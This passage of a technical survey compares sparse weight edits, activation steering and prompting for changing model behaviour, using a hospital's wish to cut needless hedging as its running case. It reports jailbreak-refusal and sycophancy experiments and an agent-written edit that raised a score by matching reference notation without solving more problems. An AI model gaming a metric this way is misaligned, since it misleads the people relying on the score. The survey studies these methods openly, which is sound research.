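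Sun and colleagues tested three behaviours, with two main models for each. For safety, they measured how often LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct refused harmful requests disguised by two automated jailbreak methods. For truthfulness, they checked whether Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. They also tried to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B. They report that, at equal scores on ability tests, the edits beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening. They didn't compare any edit with a prompt.

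They later added larger models and other kinds of model. The table shows the behaviour score and the average score on three ability tests (school mathematics, programming questions and common sense), both as percentages.

| Model | Aim | Behaviour | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Refuse jailbreaks | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Refuse jailbreaks | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
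| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Refuse jailbreaks | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Prefer true answers | 40.3 → 53.1 | 65.8 → 62.7 |

The edit makes models much safer, but it can also greatly reduce their abilities. In LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Steering did worse on the same model, reaching at most 79.4% refusals with an ability score of 37.9%. Qwen lost almost no ability, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

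For a similar increase in unnecessary refusals, the edit also made the model refuse more jailbreaks than steering did. LLaMA-2-7B refused 60.1% of harmless questions that sound risky before the edit and 66.4% after it. With steering at a strength that gave nearly the same rate (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 88.1% after the edit.

The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks, because the rise from 40% to 53% could come partly from disrupting a bias towards common misconceptions rather than from the model becoming better at recognising the truth. Each question has two options, so random choice would score about 50%, and LLaMA-3-8B started below that. A control edit with no sparsity left the model scoring zero on every ability test, but it still scored 57.95% on truthfulness, compared with 53.1% for the sparse edit.

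The edit shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning on a set of competition mathematics problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable, but some of their other results suggest that the edit reduces it. On GPQA, the edited model got 44.4% right, while a variant of the edit that barely shortened reasoning on the mathematics problems scored 67.5%.

They also replaced each part of the method in turn. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average all six main models.

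| Version of the edit | Behaviour | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.786 | 0.544 |
| Input direction taken from the average input | 0.761 | 0.406 |
| Input direction taken from the weights alone | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| Raw score instead of a cosine | 0.413 | 0.094 |
| Fixed number of top components | 0.606 | 0.447 |
| No sparsity | 0.350 | 0.217 |

The first comparison supports the choice of $k$. Using the average input as the trigger made the edit act on nearly everything. The behaviour changed about as much, but ability fell. The collapse with raw scores is harder to interpret, because raw scores are on a different scale and the same $\rho$ may not suit them. The behaviour column also slightly favours the complete method, because it measures shortening relative to that method's own result and caps the score at 1.

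Sparsity helped on average, but not in every model. The edit without sparsity broke LLaMA-3-8B, but in Gemma-2-2B it did slightly better than the sparse edit, scoring 57.95% against 57.0% on truthfulness and 45.1% against 44.4% on ability. The hospital would need to test both edits to know which does less damage.

### Heads for some behaviours, neurons for others

Steer2Edit penalizes head and neuron edits separately, which revealed the contrast noted earlier. The edits for safety and truthfulness changed a few heads, while those for shorter reasoning made small changes to many neurons. The safety edits were concentrated in later layers. In Gemma, most of the edit strengths for truthfulness were negative, so the edit worked mainly by weakening components that promoted false answers.

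Sun and colleagues confirmed this by editing heads and neurons separately. Editing only heads produced most of the gain in safety and truthfulness but barely shortened the reasoning. Editing only neurons shortened it smoothly. The score cut-offs they searched, below which a component received no edit, show the same difference. They ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 for heads when editing refusal in LLaMA-2-7B, and from about 0.03 to 0.16 for neurons when editing reasoning in Qwen3-4B, so weaker alignment could be enough for neurons.

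These results show only where this method works, and a different scoring rule might favour other components. But they suggest a sensible first experiment for the hospital. If cutting needless hedges resembles truthfulness, editing heads alone should produce most of the effect. If it is more like cutting length, the edit will have to cover many neurons and could only loosely be called a circuit edit. Formality could depend on either heads or neurons, since the Style Modulation Heads are attention heads, while Lai and colleagues found style neurons near the output.

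The selected components weren't the only reason the edits worked. Sun and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' method, which uses probes to pick heads and then steers them, on refusal in LLaMA-2-7B. At about the same ability score, it reached 70.5% refusals, compared with 88.2% for Steer2Edit. Because each method chose its own heads, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the choice of heads and how much from the form of the change. Training a rank-one update on examples of the desired behaviour had little effect on any of the three behaviours, even though the update was mathematically similar to Steer2Edit's.

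A hedging edit would probably rely on a judge model to sort the example answers, and the choice of judge affects the result somewhat. For truthfulness, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label to 83.8% of 408 answers. Edits built from the two sets of labels both raised LLaMA-3-8B's truthfulness score, to 53.1% and 50.6% respectively. The second edit did not reduce overall ability (66.3%, against 65.8% before the edit). The hospital could build a separate edit from each of two judges' labels and keep the one that does better on the tuning questions.

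### Training only the circuit

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used training to find a weight change meant to make a model refuse one category of request, such as help with a crime, while still answering ordinary questions.

They began with harmful prompts and attached the start of either a refusal ("I can't assist with that") or a compliant answer ("Absolutely! I'd be delighted"). They then used EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, to score the output channels of the MLP layers by how much each contributed to the difference between the two. The highest-scoring 15% or 20% of channels became the mask.

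Next, they trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one with refusals and the other with compliant answers. The mask kept every weight outside the circuit fixed in both copies. They subtracted one set of weights from the other and added a multiple of the difference to the original model:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^{+}$ is the copy trained to refuse, and $\theta^{-}$ is the copy trained to comply. Suppose a weight inside the mask starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.53 in the first copy and 0.51 in the second. The difference is 0.02, so with $\alpha = 2$ the edit adds 0.04 and the weight becomes 0.54. Subtracting removes changes that both copies share, such as those from learning the topic of the prompts, and should leave the ones specific to refusing.

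The subtraction seems to matter. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained models only on refusals, without a mask, the models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model and category. A hospital using this approach should train one copy on direct answers and the other on hedged versions of the same answers, because training only on direct answers could make the model blunt about everything.

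The edit reportedly affects under 5% of the model's parameters, although the mask selects up to 20% of the channels. The percentages differ because the mask applies only to the MLP output matrices of the eligible layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrices in the 31 eligible layers contain about 1.82 billion weights, or 23% of the model's 8.03 billion. A 20% mask therefore covers about 4.5% of all the weights, and a 15% mask about 3.4%.

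A channel may also be a coordinate of the residual stream rather than a neuron. In the paper's notation, a channel is one neuron's direction, but the channel count suggests otherwise. The 31 layers have 126,976 channels, of which the 20% mask selects 25,395. Each layer therefore has 4,096 channels, which matches the width of the residual stream, and not the layer's 14,336 neurons. If so, training a channel changes one entry in the direction of every neuron in the layer. The edit is fairly sparse in weights, but it may not be sparse at all in the number of components it changes.

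### Does the mask help?

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six Llama and Gemma models on five categories of request. To see what the mask contributed, they also trained an edit of the same MLP output matrices without the mask. They tuned both versions toward similar rates of refusal on harmful prompts. Five of the 30 model-category combinations show the range of results, in percent of prompts refused.

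| Model and category | Harmful, no mask | Harmless, no mask | Harmful, mask | Harmless, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, crime | 86.0 | 15.4 | 83.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, sexual | 65.8 | 2.4 | 84.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sexual | 75.0 | 3.4 | 74.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sexual | 63.6 | 3.8 | 63.8 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, health | 32.8 | 3.2 | 24.2 | 8.4 |

The mask clearly helps in the first row, which is the paper's main example. In the third row it makes almost no difference, and in the last the masked edit is worse on both measures. Across all 30 combinations, the mask improved both measures in at least eight and neither in three. In most of the others, it improved one measure and worsened the other.

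The two versions differed in training method and length as well as the mask. The unmasked edit used LoRA, a technique that trains a pair of small matrices in place of each full one, and ran for 25 passes over the data. The masked edit trained the selected weights directly for 8 passes. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A cleaner test applied the same training to the lowest-scoring channels instead of the highest. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 20 percentage points more harmful prompts on average when the circuit chosen by EAP-IG was edited than when the lowest-scoring channels were. Some of this gap could be due to a weaker edit, since the model with the lowest-scoring channels edited refused fewer than 2% of harmless prompts and could have been edited more strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, the average gap was under 4 points. Editing the channels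 EAP-IG scored lowest could still produce most of the new behaviour. This fits the finding of Hase and colleagues that the place where a model stores something needn't be the best place to edit it.

An unmasked edit to the whole of Gemma 3 4B did surprisingly well at a strength of 1.0, refusing 83.0% of sexual requests and 3.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% for the masked edit. At 1.5, the strength used in the paper's main comparison, the unmasked edit refused 99.0% of sexual requests but also 32.2% of harmless prompts. This steep rise in unwanted refusals makes its strength hard to set. For the hospital, a mask may help more by widening the range of safe strengths than by improving the result at the best one.

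Anyone repeating the experiment should tune the edit strength themselves, because the paper lists it as 3.0 in one place and 0.7 in another for the same edit to Llama 3.1 8B.

### Spillover and combined edits

In the two models that Kasliwal and colleagues examined most closely, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original model's and mathematics scores within 2.5. Scores for following precise instructions fell further, by up to 8.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B. This drop could matter to a hospital that plans to use an edit for hedging and prompts for everything else.

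The edits were less specific to a category than the word "selective" suggests, because the masks for any two categories overlapped heavily. On average, 57% of the channels in either mask were in both, compared with about 11% for two random masks of the same size. The edit for crime also raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on a small set of legal prompts from 65% to 100%. If hedging has a similar shared core, an edit meant to remove needless disclaimers about common painkillers could also remove warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

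Sharing does make edits easier to combine. To merge two edits, Kasliwal and colleagues added them together and halved the result, so a weight that only one edit altered received half of that change. In Gemma 3 4B, merging the edits for sexual and health requests lowered refusals of sexual requests from 88.2% to 82.2% and refusals of health requests from 53.0% to 39.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%. Since merging halves each edit, some weakening in all three figures is expected. A hospital that wants less hedging and more formality could merge two edits this way, but it would need to retune their combined strength.

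All these results concern refusal, which uses a few stock phrases and usually shows in the first words of an answer. The experiments generated no more than 50 tokens per answer. Kasliwal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method works for behaviours with subtler wording. Hedging and formality occur throughout a text, so the training examples would have to be complete answers, and the two versions would share most of their words.

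*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) aims to improve mathematical reasoning by finding the pivotal tokens at which a model's working goes right or wrong, then updating only the components that favour the right continuation. Accuracy rose by up to 11.4% with changes to as few as 1.59% of the components, and scores on general knowledge and truthfulness tests hardly changed. For hedging, the pivotal token might be the "may" in "may cause", where the cautious and direct versions of a sentence diverge. Focusing on such tokens would avoid spending most of the training on words that both versions share, although nobody appears to have tried this for style.

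### Edits written by an agent

An agent can design the edit in place of an engineer. *Scalpel and Brush* tests this with a program in which a language model (here DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) writes and runs its own code. The agent had full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and could test up to 50 edits per run. One task was to raise the model's score on differential equations, which measured how closely the text of each answer matched a reference answer. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, the agent raised the score by 24% to 32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another. A separate check showed that the model solved no more equations than before. Its score rose because it now wrote formulas in the same notation as the reference answers.

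This failed to improve mathematics, but it is one of the closest results to a formality edit. The content stayed equally correct while its written form changed, and a prompt instruction didn't have the same effect. It also shows what could happen if the hospital asked an agent to minimise a count of hedge words, since the agent could lower the count by any means that worked.

The agent did improve performance on a second task, naming the emotion in Reddit comments. A score that balances performance across seven emotions, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. But when the researchers used a standard statistical method to fill in the rows of weights that the agent had chosen, the score was 0.424. The agent's main contribution was therefore finding where and how to edit, and the researchers haven't established whether an ordinary search could have found the same place.

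The researchers compared each of the agent's edits with random edits of the same shape. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the experiment that prompted their work, had no such control. In that experiment, a leading language model changed 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it repeating itself while reasoning, and accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A random change of the same size might also have broken some of the loops, because endless repetition is such a disruptive fault.

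## Measuring the effect against prompting

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit mainly with other steering methods, and Kasliwal and colleagues mainly compared an edit that used a mask with one that didn't. A hospital that already uses an instruction needs to know whether an edit removes more needless hedges than the instruction does, without making the answers worse. None of the experiments below measured hedging or formality, and most steered the model while it ran instead of changing its weights. Prompting did best in the largest experiment, and where it did worse than the alternative, the prompt was usually short and untuned.

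### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because earlier tests of steering had covered only a few methods on small tasks. In AxBench, a model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. The benchmark uses two chat models, with 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAE features at those layers. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the chat model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Most of the steering methods learned from these examples, while the SAE features had been learned beforehand.

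In the test, each method answered ten general requests per concept, in up to 128 tokens. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for addressing the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. A method therefore can't win by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text falls apart.

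Each steering method had 14 available strengths per concept. Half of the requests were used to choose the best strength, and the reported score came from the other half. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which was placed before the request. The prompt had no strength to adjust, so the steering methods got more tuning.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average |
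|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.68 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

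LoReFT trains a small change to the model's internal vectors and leaves the weights fixed. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. "Difference of averages" is the kind of steering vector Ji and colleagues used for hedging. The full fine-tuning results cover only the smaller model and the first 20 concepts, so their average isn't strictly comparable with the others.

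On the smaller model, LoReFT equalled prompting and ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10. On the larger model, prompting scored about 50% higher than it had on the smaller one, while ReFT-r1 scored slightly lower. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but prompting should be harder to beat on models that follow instructions better, and current chat models follow them much better than Gemma-2-9B does.

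AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, and good detection didn't lead to good steering. The linear probe scored 0.940 for detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but was the worst method in the table for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. An engineer who picks hedging features by how accurately they detect hedges could easily find that they steer no better.

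The AxBench results apply only indirectly to the hospital. Most of the concepts are topics or particular words, which are easy to name in a prompt. Formality is also easy to name, but reducing hedging means removing a concept from the output, and AxBench only tests adding one. None of the methods tested edits selected heads or neurons, so AxBench provides a target score for a sparse edit but doesn't show whether one could reach it.

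### Better-chosen features

The SAE features did badly in AxBench partly because of their labels. An automated process wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these often missed abstract concepts. If a feature labelled "dinosaurs" actually promotes something else, steering with it earns no points, however strong its effect.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a given tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They matched features with the tags those features predicted best, ignoring tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts. They also discarded features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

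They then ran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with tags from 11 sites and 20 possible strengths for each feature. Features from several sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (around 0.6 on this model). Random features with the old labels scored about as badly as before, so the gain came from the new selection and labels.

Prompting still outperformed the SAE features, although the paper's title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen describe the features as "still not fully competitive with prompting". The tie with LoRA is also uncertain, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the features were tested on simple tags such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too.

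Feature steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and from answering the request. When the team steered with an alcohol feature and asked for "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. With an ornithology feature, it described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches. The judge gave that answer no points for including the concept, so some of the scores are clearly wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, more useful for research than for a deployed product.

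They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This concern matters when comparing theories of how models work, but the hospital downloads a model that already has this training and has no reason to ignore it.

If the hospital tries SAE features, the labelling method is worth copying. Staff could mark which answers are needlessly hedged, and an engineer could match features to those marks instead of searching the features' automated descriptions for "caution". The choice of model could be a problem, though, since the team didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

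### Attention heads against a system prompt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested a small set of components more directly in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. After the model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then changes to wrong ones.

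The researchers trained a probe on each attention head of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B to distinguish sycophantic answers, where the model gave in to the user, from answers where it did not. While the model ran, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes away from sycophancy. The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then applied the same settings to questions from MMLU and from ARC, a science test. The table gives sycophancy rates in percent, so lower is better.

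| Model and test | Original | System prompt | Heads, random direction | Heads, probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, TruthfulQA | 40.7 | 40.7 | 45.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU | 52.0 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3, ARC | 52.4 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2, TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 37.5 | 42.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU | 63.9 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.2, ARC | 53.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

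Steering the heads worked better than the prompt in five of the six rows, and the two did about equally well in Llama on MMLU. However, the TruthfulQA test set was probably small, since the percentages fit 164 questions, a fifth of the full dataset. If so, Gemma gave up 31 of 90 correct answers with the steered heads and 42 of 103 with the prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce. For Llama, the counts would be 21 of 84 and 36 of 96, respectively, and chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

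The rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of first answers, which was higher with the prompt. Gemma's first answers were right 62.8% of the time with the prompt, compared with 54.8% for the steered heads and 52.4% for the original model. After the challenge, the steered heads did better, with 53.6% right against 48.1% for the prompt. The better method for Gemma therefore depends on how often the user argues with it. In Llama, the prompt had a clear advantage on first answers (58.5% against 51.2%), but the two methods were nearly equal after the challenge (48.2% for the prompt and 49.3% for the steered heads).

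The prompt was reasonable but not strong. It told the model to be truthful and not to "blindly adhere or agree to the user's statements if they are incorrect". A user who asks "are you sure?" hasn't stated anything incorrect, so the instruction barely covers the test. An instruction to keep an answer unless the user offers new evidence would have fit the test better. Genadi and colleagues tried many combinations of head count and steering strength but only one prompt.

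The experiment gives stronger evidence for steering attention heads instead of other components than for steering heads instead of prompting. Steering with probes on the MLP layers or the residual stream slightly increased sycophancy in Gemma on TruthfulQA, and in Llama it did no better than applying a random direction to the heads. If hedging works similarly, the hospital could sensibly start with heads.

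### Repairing a model that gives bad advice

Unwanted behaviour is harder to correct with a prompt when training has built it into the model. An exploratory experiment in 2026 used a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. As the model ran, the experimenter replaced the outputs of 17 of its attention heads with those of the original model on the same question. A judge then rated the replies to 36 medical questions without knowing which method had produced each one.

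| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Safety instruction | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Telling the model to be careful left 23 unsafe answers, whereas showing it three careful answers left 9. The examples also beat every internal method except replacing the heads. If the instruction had been the only prompt tested, even removing one direction would have looked better than prompting. The hospital therefore has good reason to test a prompt with examples before concluding that prompting doesn't work.

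Replacing the heads left only one unsafe answer, the same number as the original model gave. But the method needs a second model that already behaves well, and it has to run both models on every question. The hospital has no version of its model that hedges correctly, and if it had one, it could use that version instead. The experiment was also small, and the bad-advice model came from a single training run.

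### Emotion in a small model

Emotional tone is more like formality than sycophancy or safety is. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) steered 25 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B to make its answers joyful, angry, sad, surprised or disgusted. To find the direction for joy, they added "Answer with joy:" to the start of requests and recorded how the heads' activations changed. They then applied the same change to the heads' activations on requests without the prefix. A separate classifier labelled the emotion of each answer.

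The classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered answers and in 53.1% of the prompted ones. Those averages cover very different results for the five emotions:

| Emotion | Prompted (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0 | 87.8 |
| Sadness | 53.1 | 89.8 |
| Surprise | 32.7 | 79.6 |
| Disgust | 75.5 | 67.3 |
| Anger | 55.1 | 24.5 |

Steering did far better than prompting for three emotions, slightly worse for disgust and much worse for anger. All ten percentages are multiples of 1/49, which suggests 49 answers per emotion. That is enough to trust the large differences, but the gap for disgust is only four answers.

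This was the weakest of the prompts. The baseline seems to have been the same short prefix that supplied the steering direction, on a model with only a billion parameters. A prompt that described a joyful tone, or included two joyful answers, might have performed much closer to steering. Saurez and colleagues also chose the number of heads based on performance but left the prefix unchanged.

The experiment does show that steering can amplify a prompt's effect. The direction came from the prefix, yet for three emotions it worked much better than the prefix. An engineer could try the same with "Answer formally:", which needs no dataset of formal text. The facts in the answers would need checking, because steering the tone sometimes changed them too. One sad answer credited an invention to "Alexander Bonniweeper" instead of Alexander Graham Bell. Factual accuracy averaged 89.6%, close to the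 90.1% for prompting, but it was only 81% for sadness and 78% for disgust.

### Robustness to hostile prompts

Other text the model reads can weaken an instruction, including text written to defeat it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that steering is more robust than prompting for this reason. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, compares SAE features on safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. It keeps the features that activate both more strongly and more often on the safe answers, then combines them into one steering vector.

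The safety columns below show the percentage of tests in which Gemma-2-9B avoided harmful output. SafeEdit contains 48 kinds of jailbreak, while RealToxicPrompts uses ordinary-looking text that tends to lead to toxic replies. The last column shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | SafeEdit | RealToxicPrompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 97.4 | 75.7 |
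| Hand-written prompt | 78.7 | 98.4 | 74.8 |
| Automatically written prompt | 75.6 | 98.9 | 75.7 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 91.5 | 98.8 | 75.2 |
| Steering Target Atoms | 95.8 | 99.3 | 71.7 |

Nearly all of steering's advantage comes from the jailbreaks. On RealToxicPrompts, the better prompt was within half a point of the best steering method. Jailbreaks are less relevant to the hospital's instruction about hedging, since few nurses try to trick a model into ignoring it. Most of the advantage doesn't depend on selecting features. An ordinary steering vector beat the hand-written prompt by 12.7 points on SafeEdit, and selecting features added another 4.3 but somewhat reduced performance in mathematics.

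Wang and colleagues used a better prompting baseline than the previous two experiments. They took one prompt from earlier work, generated another with AxBench's method, and tried placing them before the request, after it and at the start of the answer. Steering worked better than prompting in every case. They also turned the prompts into steering vectors by running the model on a prompt followed by a space and on the space alone, then taking the difference between the activations at the space. These vectors protected the model significantly better than the prompts they came from. Since the wording was the same, the improvement must come from how the signal enters the model. They found that steering increased the model's attention to the harmful part of the request, which jailbreaks try to hide.

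They also claim that steering offers a wider range of control. With up to 16 safe or unsafe examples in the prompt, the SafeEdit score ranged from 58.8% to 83.4%. With steering strengths from −10 to 10, it ranged from 16.6% to 100%. But part of this range is useless. At strengths above 5, the model scored 100% but its fluency dropped sharply, and at strengths below −8, it also scored 100% because it repeated harmless words. A hedging score would have the same weakness, since incoherent text contains no hedges.

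Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method worked less well on personality. Hedging and formality are more like personality than like resistance to jailbreaks, so the hospital shouldn't expect the safety results to carry over.

### How steering can imitate a prompt

Turning a prompt into a vector raises a more basic question: can steering do exactly what a prompt does? Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, answer it for a single attention head. When a head updates the current token, it gives each earlier token $j$ a weight $a_j$ and takes some information $v_j$ from it. Its output is the weighted average

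$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Adding a prompt token $p$ adds $a_p v_p$ to the top of this fraction and $a_p$ to the bottom. Steering can't add a token, but it can change the last token of the question, $n$, so that it does the work of both. Its new weight and information have to be

$$a'_n = a_n + a_p, \qquad v'_n = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

Suppose the last token has weight 2 and value 1, the prompt token has weight 2 and value 4, and all the other tokens together have weight 6 and value 0. With the prompt token, the output is $(2 + 8)/10 = 1$. Without it, raising the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 2.5 gives the same output, $10/10 = 1$.

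Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector can make this change if some direction alters how much attention the token gets without altering the information the head takes from it. The vector can then set the information first and correct the attention weight afterwards.

The match is exact only for one attention head and one state of the attending token. That state changes as the model generates text. The match stays exact under some of these changes, and for the rest the error grows at most in proportion to how far the state has moved. In tests on a real model's attention computation, the error did grow with this distance, and it generally also grew with the number of prompt tokens and steered positions. This suggests that the hospital's fifteen-token instruction is harder to imitate than a single word would be. The proof also doesn't show that a steering vector can reproduce a prompt's effect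 on the whole model.

The comparison suggested steering only at the beginning, which is where a prompt acts. A prompt influences the rest of the answer only when later tokens attend to it, whereas most steering methods intervene at every new token. Prefix Steering applies an existing steering vector only briefly, starting at the last token of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu report that, across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less harm to the model's other abilities. They describe this trade-off between effect and harm as competitive with prompting and sometimes better. Brief steering at the start also influenced the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning.

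This is awkward for weight edits because a stored edit acts at every token where the edited component is active, so it is more like steering throughout than like Prefix Steering. A rank-one edit might avoid this if its input direction matched only the activations at the end of a question, since it would then act mainly at that point rather than throughout the answer. An engineer would have to test whether such an input direction exists for a given head.

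### Using a prompt and an edit together

Edits and prompts can be used together. To find out whether the combination is worthwhile, a developer can test four versions of the model: unchanged, prompted, edited, and both prompted and edited. If the edit adds much less to the prompted model's score than to the unchanged model's, the effects of the two methods overlap. In Li and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B, steering attention heads added 13 points to the unchanged model's score but only 1.9 when the prompt already contained examples, so the effects mostly overlapped.

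Combining the two methods should help more when each does something the other can't. The sycophancy experiment may be an example, because the prompt improved Gemma's first answers and the steered heads helped it keep correct ones. Genadi and colleagues didn't report testing the two together, so their results don't show whether the gains would add up.

An edit and an instruction could be combined to control hedging. The edit could reduce a disclaimer that the model adds to everything, even when instructed not to. The instruction would then only have to cover hedges that need judgement, such as keeping a hedge where the evidence is mixed, because a condition like that is hard to build into a fixed change to a few heads.

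Combining the edit with the instruction could also remove useful hedges if the instruction alone already reduces hedging to the right level. The engineer should therefore choose the edit's strength with the instruction in place, and will probably need a weaker edit than when testing it alone. The edit might also make the model worse at following instructions, as Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal edits did, in which case the combination could do worse than the prompt alone.

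Combining an edit with a prompt seems less necessary for formality, because a model can usually write formally when asked. An edit would be useful mainly if the model kept slipping back into a casual tone, or if the instruction, however strongly or mildly worded, made its writing stiff and wordy.

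## Counting the cost of an edit and of a prompt

An edit that works no better than a prompt could still be worth making if it saved money. A prompt adds a small cost to every request, while most of an edit's cost comes before the first request. The edit therefore saves money only after enough requests, usually millions for a short instruction like the hospital's.

### What the hospital would pay for

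Suppose the hospital's instruction has grown to 150 tokens because the staff added a rule about when to keep a hedge. Someone has to write and test ten or twenty wordings of it. The instruction also takes up room in the context, the limited amount of text a model can read at once, though 150 tokens is a tiny part of what current models accept.

For an edit, the hospital needs contrasting examples, computing time for the search and tuning, and its own round of tests. The number of examples needed varies widely. Contrastive Neuron Attribution sometimes needed only eight pairs of prompts. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, used 31,900 labelled examples to find the attention heads for two kinds of moral reasoning, and another 14,167 moral dilemmas to find the steering directions. They took all of these from public datasets, but the hospital would have to label its own answers.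 At 30 seconds each, labelling 31,900 answers would take about 266 hours.

Staff time probably makes up most of the cost of an edit, with computing a smaller expense. Kasliwal and colleagues had to train the model twice for each refusal edit, but to try another strength afterwards they only had to rescale the edit and test it again. Testing can be cheap too. If the hospital tried forty versions of an edit on 200 questions each, a judge model would have to read 8,000 answers, which would cost $8 at 500 tokens per answer and $2 per million tokens.

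### The break-even point

Let $E$ be the one-time cost of the edit, $P$ the one-time cost of writing and testing the prompt, and $c$ the cost of sending the prompt once. The edit has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{E - P}{c}$$

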